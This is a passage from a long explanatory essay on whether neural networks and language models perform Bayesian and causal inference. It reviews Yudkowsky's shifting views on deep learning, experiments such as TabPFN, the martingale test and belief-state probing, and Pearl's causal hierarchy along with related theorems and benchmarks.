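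Yudkowsky made the clearest concession in a series of online conversations that MIRI published in 2021. He wrote that AI based on deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He used the mistake to warn that AI might also begin to improve itself rapidly at a lower level of ability than he thought necessary.

In 2023 Yudkowsky told the interviewer Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had expected the technology to become. In his TED talk that year, he made a wild guess that AI would surpass humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". He called modern AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers that developers adjust until they inexplicably start to work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, also centers its case on this lack of understanding.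 It describes AI systems as grown rather than crafted and argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

He had already called neural networks opaque and dangerous in 2008. By 2023 he no longer doubted that methods nobody understands could produce general intelligence, perhaps without another breakthrough.

The date of the change is uncertain. One LessWrong user remembers a Facebook group discussion, sometime between 2014 and 2017, in which Yudkowsky accepted deep learning's success as evidence but still leaned towards symbolic methods and did not think neural networks were the most direct route to general AI. This memory is unverified, and nobody produced the post when another user asked for it. The story that AlphaGo surprised him is second-hand, from someone who had heard it from a former MIRI employee.

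### The 2023 dispute over the 2008 essays

As language models improved, LessWrong readers went back to Yudkowsky's 2008 essays and disagreed about what the essays had said. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, thought they showed that Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to lead to powerful AI. He proposed a Bayesian test that compared how likely Yudkowsky was to write each quotation if he expected the networks to succeed with how likely he was to write it if he did not. Turner's quotations included "no fan of neurons", the comparison with a voodoo doll, and a gibe calling neural network enthusiasts "aging hippies".

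The other side answered that Yudkowsky had been attacking bad arguments. A design that shares one feature with the brain need not share its intelligence, and that was still true in 2023. The networks of 2008 also lacked things that later ones needed, so just making them wider would not have achieved much. Yudkowsky had also written enthusiastically about the running robot with its twenty artificial neurons.

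The robot is weak evidence for this reading. Yudkowsky admired it because its builders knew what every neuron did, unlike the builders of a large trained network. The rest of the defence is right about the logic of the essays, but if Yudkowsky had expected neural networks to succeed, he would probably have said so when he attacked the bad arguments for them.

One defender of Yudkowsky suggested that he might have kept quiet about the promise of neural networks to avoid speeding up dangerous research. Turner replied that Yudkowsky could have published an encrypted prediction and revealed it later, or not discussed the subject. The defender did not claim that Yudkowsky had foreseen deep learning, and agreed that the episode counts against his judgement of which research will work. Turner said they now agreed on the point he had originally wanted to discuss.

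Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, offered a third reading. He held that Yudkowsky's main objection had always been that neural networks were black boxes, and so extremely hard to make safe. In Gwern's view, Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Gwern himself and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at the subject.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risk supports much of this. It lists neural networks among the most powerful techniques of the time, and describes a "nightmare scenario" in which mature, publicly available techniques combine into an unsafe AI while nobody has the techniques to build a safe one. Someone certain that neural networks would fail had no reason to fear that, so the chapter is also good evidence against the strongest version of Turner's reading, which is that the essays predicted such a failure. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?" itself, Yudkowsky wrote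 "not yet succeeding" beside the word "failing".

Gwern's account fits the blog posts less well. The posts hardly mention safety when they discuss neural networks, and mainly criticize the lack of any good reason to expect intelligence from such networks. The error was also about more than timing. Yudkowsky had written that an idea will not work until its builder knows that it will, which would still have been false if deep learning had arrived later.

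## Whether trained neural networks carry out Bayesian inference

Yudkowsky claimed that any process that produces accurate beliefs has Bayesian structure somewhere in it. Large neural networks are a good test of this claim because nobody designed them to be Bayesian. But as with the unit that diagnosed flat batteries, a researcher can usually find some prior afterwards that makes a network's output look like a posterior. For a fair test, researchers have to fix the prior first, work out the correct answer and then compare the network's output with it.

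Even a perfect match would show only that the network's outputs agree with Bayes' rule on one kind of data. Its builders still might not be able to see which hypotheses it was weighing, or to check its inference in a new situation.

### Why training on many tasks favours Bayes' rule

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. For each training example, someone draws a coin, flips it several times and shows a network the results one by one, without telling it that there are two kinds of coin. Before each flip, the network outputs a probability q of heads. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

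Of 1,000 sequences that begin with heads, about 800 come from the first kind of coin and 200 from the second. The next flip is heads in 640 of the 800 and 40 of the 200, or 680 in all. The average loss on that flip is therefore

−0.68 × ln q − 0.32 × ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.68. A network that outputs 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693, and one that outputs 0.8, as if it were sure of the coin, has 0.667. At 0.68 the loss is 0.627.

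Bayes' theorem gives the same number. After one head, the posterior probability of the first kind of coin is 0.8, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is the posterior predictive distribution, the average of what each hypothesis predicts, weighted by its posterior:

P(next | data) = Σ P(next | θ) × P(θ | data)

After two heads it gives 76%, and after a head and a tail it gives 50%. In general, a network's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior predictive distribution and the network's output. Training that reduces the loss therefore moves the network's output towards the Bayesian answer, and the mixture of tasks acts as the prior.

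The argument does not determine how the network arrives at its answer. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that the network may run different algorithms, including some that resemble gradient descent, as long as they predict well on the training tasks. The argument also assumes that the network is large enough and trains for long enough.

A more serious limit is that the argument covers only data like the training data. If a coin has two heads, the ideal network still gives heads a probability of only 80% after twenty heads in a row. If a trick coin alternates between heads and tails, the network gives heads a probability of 50% after six flips, although the pattern is obvious to a person. In both cases the network's inference is correct given its prior, but that prior excludes the actual coin.

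### In-context learning as inference about documents

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continued with "Polish". This ability surprised researchers because the model had been trained only to predict text.

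Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of document it is reading. Short biographies, for instance, often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Each kind of document corresponds to a latent "concept", and

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

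Suppose a model allows for 1,000 equally likely concepts, and each example in the prompt is four times as probable under "biography" as under any other. After five examples the posterior probability of "biography" is 51%, and after ten it is 99.9%.

However, prompts contain jumps that are rare in real biographies, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these jumps can count as evidence for the wrong concept. If each jump favours the wrong concepts by a factor of two, each example favours the right concept by a factor of two instead of four, and the model needs twenty examples to give it a probability of 99.9%. If each jump favours the wrong concepts by a factor of more than four, extra examples make the model less likely to find the right one. Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, a perfect predictor of the training text gives the best possible answers if the evidence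 within each example outweighs the worst misleading effect of the jumps. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump.

The proof is about a perfect predictor, so they also trained real networks. They generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million words and symbols in total, from a mixture of five hidden Markov models. Prompts contained up to 64 examples. With a vocabulary of 50 and the longest prompts, the results were:

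| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM, an older type of network | 1.35 | 96% |

Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from one concept, and when the documents contained every possible transition in random order. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts, which fits the theory because a Bayesian assigns zero probability to a hypothesis outside the prior.

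The LSTM's score is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. Its loss was slightly higher than that of the larger transformers, but it was far better at learning from prompts. This is probably because prompts are rare under the training distribution, so handling them badly barely raises a network's average loss. A network can therefore be nearly Bayesian on ordinary documents without being so on prompts.

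Rearranging the same four examples also changed the smallest transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Someone who knew that the examples were independent would ignore their order.

### Networks trained to output posteriors

Other researchers have used the coin-flipping argument deliberately. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer that trains on artificial data sets drawn from a chosen prior, so that it learns to output the posterior predictive distribution for a new one. This is amortised inference again, but with a whole data set as the input. TabPFN, the transformer for small tables mentioned earlier, is the best-known example. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe how they made its training data:

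1. Draw a random graph of causes and effects.
2. Give each link a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and add noise.
3. Feed random numbers into the graph to produce the rows of a table, using some of its nodes as columns and one as the target.
4. Hide the target in some rows and train the transformer to predict it from the rest of the table.

They repeated this for about 100 million tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. Nobody can write down the prior as a formula, since it exists only as the program that makes the tables.

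TabPFN was tested on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The strongest single competitor was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Task | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting categories, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Predicting categories, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting numbers, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting numbers, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

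These scores are scaled so that the best method on each data set gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the raw scores run from 0.90 to 0.92, a method with 0.915 gets 0.75, so a large gap in the table can correspond to a small gap in accuracy. The difference in speed is easier to interpret. With default settings, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average to predict categories and still beat competitors that had been tuned for four hours.

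After training, TabPFN takes 0.2 seconds to predict one new case with a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, a thousand times as long as CatBoost. Hollmann and colleagues expected other methods to do better on larger tables. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, recommends a later version for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. TabPFN's advantage may not extend to every field, since a study of medical data is titled *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

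TabPFN predicts well on the benchmarks, but that doesn't show that it computes posteriors accurately, because its predictions also depend on how closely the artificial tables it was trained on resemble real ones. To test the inference itself, researchers need problems simple enough that they can calculate the correct posterior.

*Universal priors* (2026) does this for problems in which a program estimates many related quantities at once, like the hospital death rates. The experimenters chose a prior simple enough for exact calculation, and cases hard enough that even the exact Bayesian estimate had a substantial error. The transformer's estimates differed from the exact ones by much less than that error. On inputs longer than those in training, it behaved like a Bayesian who raises each likelihood to a power α. With α = 0.5, for example, one head would move the odds between the two coins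 from 1:1 to 2:1, instead of 4:1.

In another comparison, Reuter and colleagues found that transformers often came close to posteriors computed by careful Markov chain Monte Carlo. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reports that this often held even when the test data differed somewhat from the training data. But *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites experiments in which capable transformers followed the Bayesian answer across several families of functions and departed from it outside the families they had trained on. A network's reliability on new data seems to depend on how much those data differ from its training data.

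### Language models and the martingale test

The evidence is weaker for large language models, whose training text does not come from a known prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) presents a way to test them for Bayesian inference without knowing the prior.

The test uses the fact that a Bayesian cannot learn anything by making up data. In the coin example, the probability of heads after one head is 68%. Suppose the network now invents the next flip from its own prediction. With probability 0.68 it invents heads, and its prediction rises to 76.5%. With probability 0.32 it invents tails, and its prediction falls to 50%. On average it predicts

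0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68

as before. This is the martingale property, and it must hold for any Bayesian who believes that the order of the data doesn't matter. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the company may stop or continue the trial because of evidence that the model made up.

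They tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations, had it generate many continuations, and checked whether these stayed within the range expected from an exact Bayesian program.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range, except GPT-4 for two of three coins |
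| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | All tested models failed except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diseases, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

GPT-3.5 also departed from the exact Bayesian predictions on other bell-curve data. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as they were given more coin flips, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 were closer to the correct rate. The largest GPT-3 also did better on coin flips than its successors. Falck and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained further to follow instructions. This explanation would fit the coin-flipping argument, which applies to training that rewards accurate prediction.

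They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are the least surprising, because small errors accumulate, as they do in long chains of premises that are each reliable but not certain. But the failures on bell-curve data and the medical task occurred in fairly short continuations.

I think the tests refute a narrower claim than the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which the model is Bayesian about documents rather than about coins. Suppose someone sees a series of flips that ends in tails, and thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair and that it strictly alternates. This person should give heads a probability of 75% on the next flip and 25% on the one after. Because the two probabilities differ, the predictions fail the martingale test, even though the reasoning is Bayesian. A language model is trained on many texts in which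 order matters, and it may treat a list of flips as one of them.

This defence does little to help the drug company, because the design of its trial guarantees that the order of the patients is irrelevant, and a model that treats the order as relevant gives worse answers. TabPFN avoids part of this problem because its architecture ignores the order of the rows. Falck and colleagues tested models from families released by 2023, so the results may not hold for later ones.

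### Recommending flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models update enough when they receive useful evidence. The models acted as travel agents for simulated customers. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the customer had chosen. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. Each customer had a strong preference, a weak one or none on each of these, which made 624 possible customers.

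With so few possibilities, a program could calculate the posterior exactly. It started with equal probabilities for all the customers and updated them after each choice. After five rounds, it was right 81% of the time (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*).

The language models, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 Mini and versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, did much worse. Most of them hardly improved after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did giving them the flights as plain numbers or extending the task to 30 rounds. People who played the travel agent did improve, and their accuracy was between that of the small and large models.

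A Bayesian with a strong prior also updates slowly, and the models did seem to have a strong prior. They did well from the start when the customers were real people, probably because their prior favored cheap flights, as most people do. But 30 rounds should have been enough to shift any reasonable prior, so the lack of improvement is good evidence that the models were not updating properly.

Qiu and colleagues then further trained copies of three of the smaller models. Some copies learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the customer went on to choose. Others learned from the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. Both groups improved over the rounds and overtook the larger models, but the copies that learned from the Bayesian program did better. They made the same recommendation as the program about 80% of the time.

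The Bayesian program's answers can be wrong, but they are better training examples than the oracle's correct answers because they are less noisy. They depend only on evidence that the model has also seen. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the model cannot know. Each of the oracle's answers is therefore like a single coin flip, and a network has to average over many examples to learn that the probability is 68%.

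The training also helped with flights described by new features, with hotels and, to a lesser extent, with real products in an online shop, for which nobody had written a Bayesian program. With 500 real people as customers, the trained models did better than the Bayesian program used to train them. The program assumed that customers always follow their preferences, but people often do not. Explicit probability models may therefore be useful for training networks even where they are too rigid to perform the task well. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is a more recent attempt at this kind of training.

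The results also count against the idea that training on text automatically produces a good general Bayesian reasoner, since these models could learn to update but had not learned to do so well from text. Qiu and colleagues left open whether the study's training would help larger models or those trained to reason at length before answering.

### Looking for beliefs inside a network

All these experiments compare outputs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network for the beliefs themselves.

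One of their examples is a machine that repeats a cycle of three steps: it prints 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who arrives in the middle gives each step a 1/3 chance of being next. If the machine prints 1, the odds are 2 to 1 that it was the fixed 1 rather than the random digit. If it then prints 0, the observer considers the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next.

At that point, the observer gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, the same as on arrival, but the two states of belief are different. If the next digit is 0, the observer who has seen 1 and 0 knows that a 1 must follow, while an observer who has just arrived gives 1 a probability of only 2/3. To achieve low loss on later digits, a network therefore has to keep track of more than its next prediction.

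Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of small hidden Markov models and recorded their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. For every input they also calculated the correct belief b, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. They then used linear regression to find weights W and constants c such that

b ≈ W × activations + c

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for one of their models the correct beliefs form a fractal. The regression recovered this fractal from the transformer's 64 activations. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

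Another of their models had 36 possible belief states, and the transformer represented them differently even though many gave the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%. In this case the beliefs were spread over several layers, with no single layer containing them all.

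The regression shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether it carries out Bayesian updates on these beliefs. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes experiments that switched off parts of small transformers that closely followed exact posteriors. Disabling one attention unit in the first layer did far more damage than disabling others, which suggests that the later steps depend on it. On sequences longer than those in training, the network's error grew smoothly with length, as one would expect if it had learned an updating rule rather than memorised answers.

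These methods let builders check a network's inference, but only where they already know the correct beliefs. Shai and colleagues' models had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Nobody has a list of the hidden states for ordinary text, and there would be far more of them than a network has activations, so a network would have to store its beliefs in some compressed form. Failing to find the beliefs would also prove little, because someone has built a transformer by hand that solves one of these tasks perfectly without storing them in a form that linear regression can find.

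Builders can also ask a language model what it believes. In a study by Qiu and colleagues, customers asked the model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they cared about price, and a separate program turned the answers into flight recommendations. These were generally better than those the model made directly. The model's stated beliefs were therefore informative, but they were not a reliable account of how it chose flights.

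## What became of Pearl's causal models

A network can update on evidence exactly as Bayes' theorem requires and still be unable to predict the effects of an intervention. In the drug records discussed earlier, 60% of the patients who took the drug recovered, but only 45% would recover if doctors gave it to everyone. By 2018 deep learning had become the dominant method in speech, vision and translation, and Pearl argued that learning machines would not reach human-level intelligence while they lacked this ability, however accurate their other predictions were.

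### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions into three levels:

- Seeing: what does a survey tell us about the election? Such questions ask for P(y | x).
- Doing: what happens if we double the price? These ask for P(y | do(x)).
- Imagining: would my headache have gone if I had not taken the aspirin? These ask for P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

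Questions about imagining require a structural causal model, because a graph with probability tables is not enough to answer them. In a structural causal model, a function sets each variable from its parents and from unobserved background factors. All the randomness comes from these factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the example of a drug for a deadly disease. One person in four has a natural resistance to the disease. With the drug, all resistant patients live and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others live. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients get.

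The model gives a different picture at each level:

- Seeing: 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, and 32% of those who don't.
- Doing: if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody did, 40% would.
- Imagining: among patients who went without the drug and died, 2.2% would have lived if they had taken it.

Untreated patients who died make up 48.3% of the population. The drug would have saved only the resistant ones, who make up 1.05% of the population, so the last figure is 1.05 / 48.3, or 2.2%. No experiment could measure this directly, because nobody can treat those patients now.

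Pearl put all of deep learning at the level of seeing, next to "textbook curve-fitting exercises". He argued that a system stays at that level, whatever its training goal, if it optimises some property of the observed data and refers to nothing outside the data. He wrote that no learning machine of the time could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered before, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?"

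The machine learning blog post *ML beyond Curve Fitting* called this an overstatement because the claim ignores reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and learns from the results. Bareinboim and colleagues' own table of the levels lists reinforcement learning under "doing".

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl's argument rests on the claim that information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this for almost all structural causal models and named the result the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost any model, there is another that gives the same probabilities at one level and different ones at the next. "Almost" means that a model whose probabilities were picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception.

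The drug records without row labels showed that seeing is not enough to predict the results of doing, since the same 1,000 records fitted two graphs that led to opposite advice. Similarly, knowing the results of doing is not enough for imagining what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, so that half the patients would recover either way, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. Both models predict the same results for every trial of the drug. But for an untreated patient who did not recover, the chance that the drug would have helped is 0% in the first model and 100% in the second.

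The effects of interventions (doing) sometimes determine the answers to counterfactual questions (imagining). If everyone in a trial recovered with the drug and nobody recovered without it, the trial would show what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that this happens in any fully deterministic model. It also proves that, without further assumptions, observations (seeing) never determine the effects of all interventions.

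Neither more data nor more computing power would remove this limit, unlike the hardness of inference in Bayesian networks, which a fast enough computer could overcome.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns what can be inferred from a given kind of data without further assumptions. A scientist with only passive records would face the same limit, and scientists get past it by experimenting or making assumptions about causes. The theorem limits a trained system's causal knowledge only if the system's data contain nothing from the higher levels.

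Text contains a great deal of information about interventions and counterfactuals. For example, a collection of documents might include both a hospital's records of a drug and reports of a randomised trial of the same drug. In the records, 60% of the patients who took the drug recovered. In the trial, a coin toss decided who got the drug, and 45% of those who got it recovered. A network that learns to predict the text can learn both numbers as ordinary conditional probabilities. But the coin toss has no causes in common with recovery, so the trial's number is also P(Y | do(X)), the probability of recovery if patients are given the drug. Text also includes court judgments and accident reports, which are largely about what would have happened otherwise.

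A commenter on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong post about an interview with Pearl, argued that people learn about causes by trying things, because what they know guides what they do. In the commenter's view, ChatGPT learns both the knowledge and the decisions by imitating people, so it can show causal reasoning without having acted during its training.

Pearl agrees about where the models get their information but draws a different conclusion. According to a summary of his view relayed in the blog post *scaling wont get you to agi* (February 2026), language models learn about treatments from doctors' interpretations rather than raw hospital data, and the doctors already have a mental model of how disease and treatment work. The summary calls this learning "from the map, not the territory". A month earlier, in an interview for Making Sense's *AI and the New Face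 of Antisemitism* (2026), he argued that more data and computing power would not lead to general AI without breakthroughs in causal reasoning.

If the models get causal knowledge from texts, though, the hierarchy theorem does not limit them, and experiments would have to show whether they can apply that knowledge to new cases. Pearl has doubts about language models, but he is not relaxed about AI. At a conference in September 2026, according to Pepperdine Graphic's *Pepperdine Hosts Two-Day Human-Centered AI Conference*, he said, "Anyone who says they can control AI is talking nonsense".

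### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In his 2018 paper Pearl also claimed that a machine cannot cope with changing conditions unless it has a causal model of its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In their setup, the world is a causal Bayesian network, and an agent makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Before the agent decides, someone intervenes on the world and tells the agent how. They showed that if the agent decides well after every such intervention, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the network.

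A small case shows how. A robot scores a point for guessing correctly whether a lawn is wet. It hears that, with probability q, someone will switch the sprinkler off, and that otherwise someone will drench the lawn with a hose. If p is the chance of a wet lawn with the sprinkler off, the lawn will be wet with probability

1 − q + pq

A good guesser says "wet" while this is above 0.5 and "dry" once it is below. Suppose the robot changes its guess at q = 0.625. Then 1 − 0.625 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. An observer can thus find P(wet | do(sprinkler off)) from the robot's guesses alone. If the same procedure with the sprinkler on gives 0.4, the sprinkler affects the lawn. If it gives 0.2 again, the sprinkler does not cause the wet lawn, though the two might still occur together.

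Richens and Everitt show that this works for all direct and indirect causes of the score, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent makes small mistakes, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the loss in score, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can work out good decisions for any such change.

The assumptions are demanding:

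- The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, alone and in random mixtures.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the world that determine its score. Guessing about the lawn qualifies, and watering it does not.
- The result covers almost all environments. In an exception, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so never affect a decision.

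*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed the restriction on decisions, so its version covers a factory robot that moves and changes things. The requirement that an agent adapt so widely is harder to relax. No one has shown that any existing system meets this requirement, and an agent that adapts to fewer changes may have learned only part of the network.

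The theorem is also less surprising than its title suggests, because an agent that hears about an intervention and responds well is already answering a question about the effects of intervening. The theorem adds that good decisions about a single score reveal every causal relation behind that score. A LessWrong writer explained the intuition in *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*. To control an outcome despite disturbances, the agent has to know how the outcome's direct causes affect it, how their own causes affect them, and so on. Yudkowsky had made a similar claim in 2008, that any mind with accurate beliefs has Bayesian structure somewhere inside it, but Richens and Everitt state the conditions for their claim and give a procedure for extracting the structure.

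Richens and Everitt's result supports Pearl's view that general intelligence needs causal models. It also counts against the idea that people must build those models in, since the theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, however its builders trained it. But Richens and Everitt point out that training can't supply causal knowledge if the training data don't determine it.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that networks can learn more than surface patterns. Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside its training data.

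### New goals instead of new conditions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment. It contrasts its result with the view of Brooks, who designed the subsumption architecture, that the world is its own best model and an agent needs no other.

In their setting, the agent sees the complete state of the environment, and each action has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between two such sequences. Suppose a robot will press a button 100 times and must choose beforehand between two goals, having a light come on more than k times or having it come on at most k times. If the robot chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and the other goal from 30 upwards, the button turns on the light about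 30% of the time.

If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in a probability recovered this way is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an action works half the time and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, goals of 51 steps give P to within about 0.11, and goals of 5,001 steps give it to within 0.011. The agent may still know little about rare events, because an error of 0.01 is large for an event with a probability of 0.001.

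Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell at about the rate the formula predicts as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. Brooks's insect robot, which lifts its leg when it hits something, seems closer to this kind of agent than to one that plans, so its success does not conflict with the theorem.

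Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new conditions. In Pearl's example of a switch and two lights, suppose both lights come on within one time step. An agent that only uses the switch can then achieve any goal involving the lights without knowing whether the first one triggers the second, but it needs to know this when somebody unplugs the first light.

Like the earlier theorem, this one shows that the agent's choices contain information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also does not cover environments with hidden variables, and most real environments have them.

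### Tests of language models

Researchers have also tested language models' causal reasoning directly. CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, has about 10,000 questions across Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining, and a formal causal program calculated the answers. According to an unsigned online guide, *the ladder*, language models did best on seeing and much worse on the other two. Prompts that led them through the causal steps helped but did not close the gap. The guide adds that in CausalBench, from 2024, models handled chains of causes well but failed when two causes shared an effect, as the burglary and the earthquake do.

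Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text. A model may answer that smoking causes cancer because the claim appears in thousands of documents. People learn most causal facts the same way, so repeating them isn't a sign of a defect. But a correct answer about smoking is weak evidence that the model can work out the effects of something unfamiliar. A fair test has to give the model causal rules that it can't have memorised.

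*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) does this with computer programs. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a hidden number and adds 1, and it returned 13 for an input of 3. What would it have returned for 5? The model has to work out that the hidden number is 4, then use it to calculate the new output, 21. In a matching question about doing, the model is told the hidden number in advance. Two models trained to reason at length, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, answered nearly all the questions about doing correctly, but fewer than half of the questions about imagining. When the program contained a certain kind of loop, models without such training mostly scored below 10% on imagining but could exceed 70% on the matching questions about doing.

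These results do not fit Pearl's charge very well. The reasoning models could predict the effects of changes, which he had placed beyond curve fitting. They often failed at the extra step of inferring a hidden value from an observed result, which is ordinary inference from evidence. However, the program's text contained the causal mechanism, so the test does not show that they could have discovered it. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and later ones are much better at programming, so the gap may have narrowed.

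Researchers still treated the problem as open in 2026. In February, *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argued that models struggle with counterfactual questions because these change a premise that the training data state as fact. The model has to detect the change and reason consistently from it. *METER* (2026), from April, has 4,145 passages, each with a question at all three levels. Using the same passage for all three questions makes it easier to tell whether a model's errors come from causal reasoning or from unfamiliarity with the subject.

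### Causal graphs in research

Pearl's causal graphs have had more success as tools for human researchers than as parts of AI systems. Epidemiologists draw them to decide which variables to adjust for in a study. Adjusting for sex gave the right answer in the drug example, but adjusting for the wrong variable can create a false result.

In a well-known case, babies with low birth weight were less likely to die if their mothers had smoked during pregnancy, which seemed to suggest that smoking protected them. Suppose that 1% of all babies have a serious birth defect that smoking does not cause. All of these babies have a low birth weight, and half of them die. Of babies without the defect, 2% die if the mother smoked and 1% if she did not. Low birth weight affects 20% of smokers' babies without the defect and 4% of non-smokers'.

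| | Mother smoked | Mother did not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all babies | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Low-weight babies with the defect | 5% | 20% |
| Deaths, low-weight babies | 4% | 11% |

Smoking makes death more likely for babies without the defect and makes no difference to the rest. But it also explains a low birth weight, as the earthquake explained the alarm, so a low-weight baby is more likely to have the defect if its mother did not smoke. A graph with arrows from both smoking and the defect to birth weight shows why researchers should not compare only low-weight babies.

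In Pearl's account, a person supplies the graph, an algorithm derives from it a formula for the causal effect, and statistical methods estimate the formula from data. He thinks deep learning excels at the estimation. But as the drug records showed, the graph can't always be checked against the data, so the answer depends on the person's assumptions being right.

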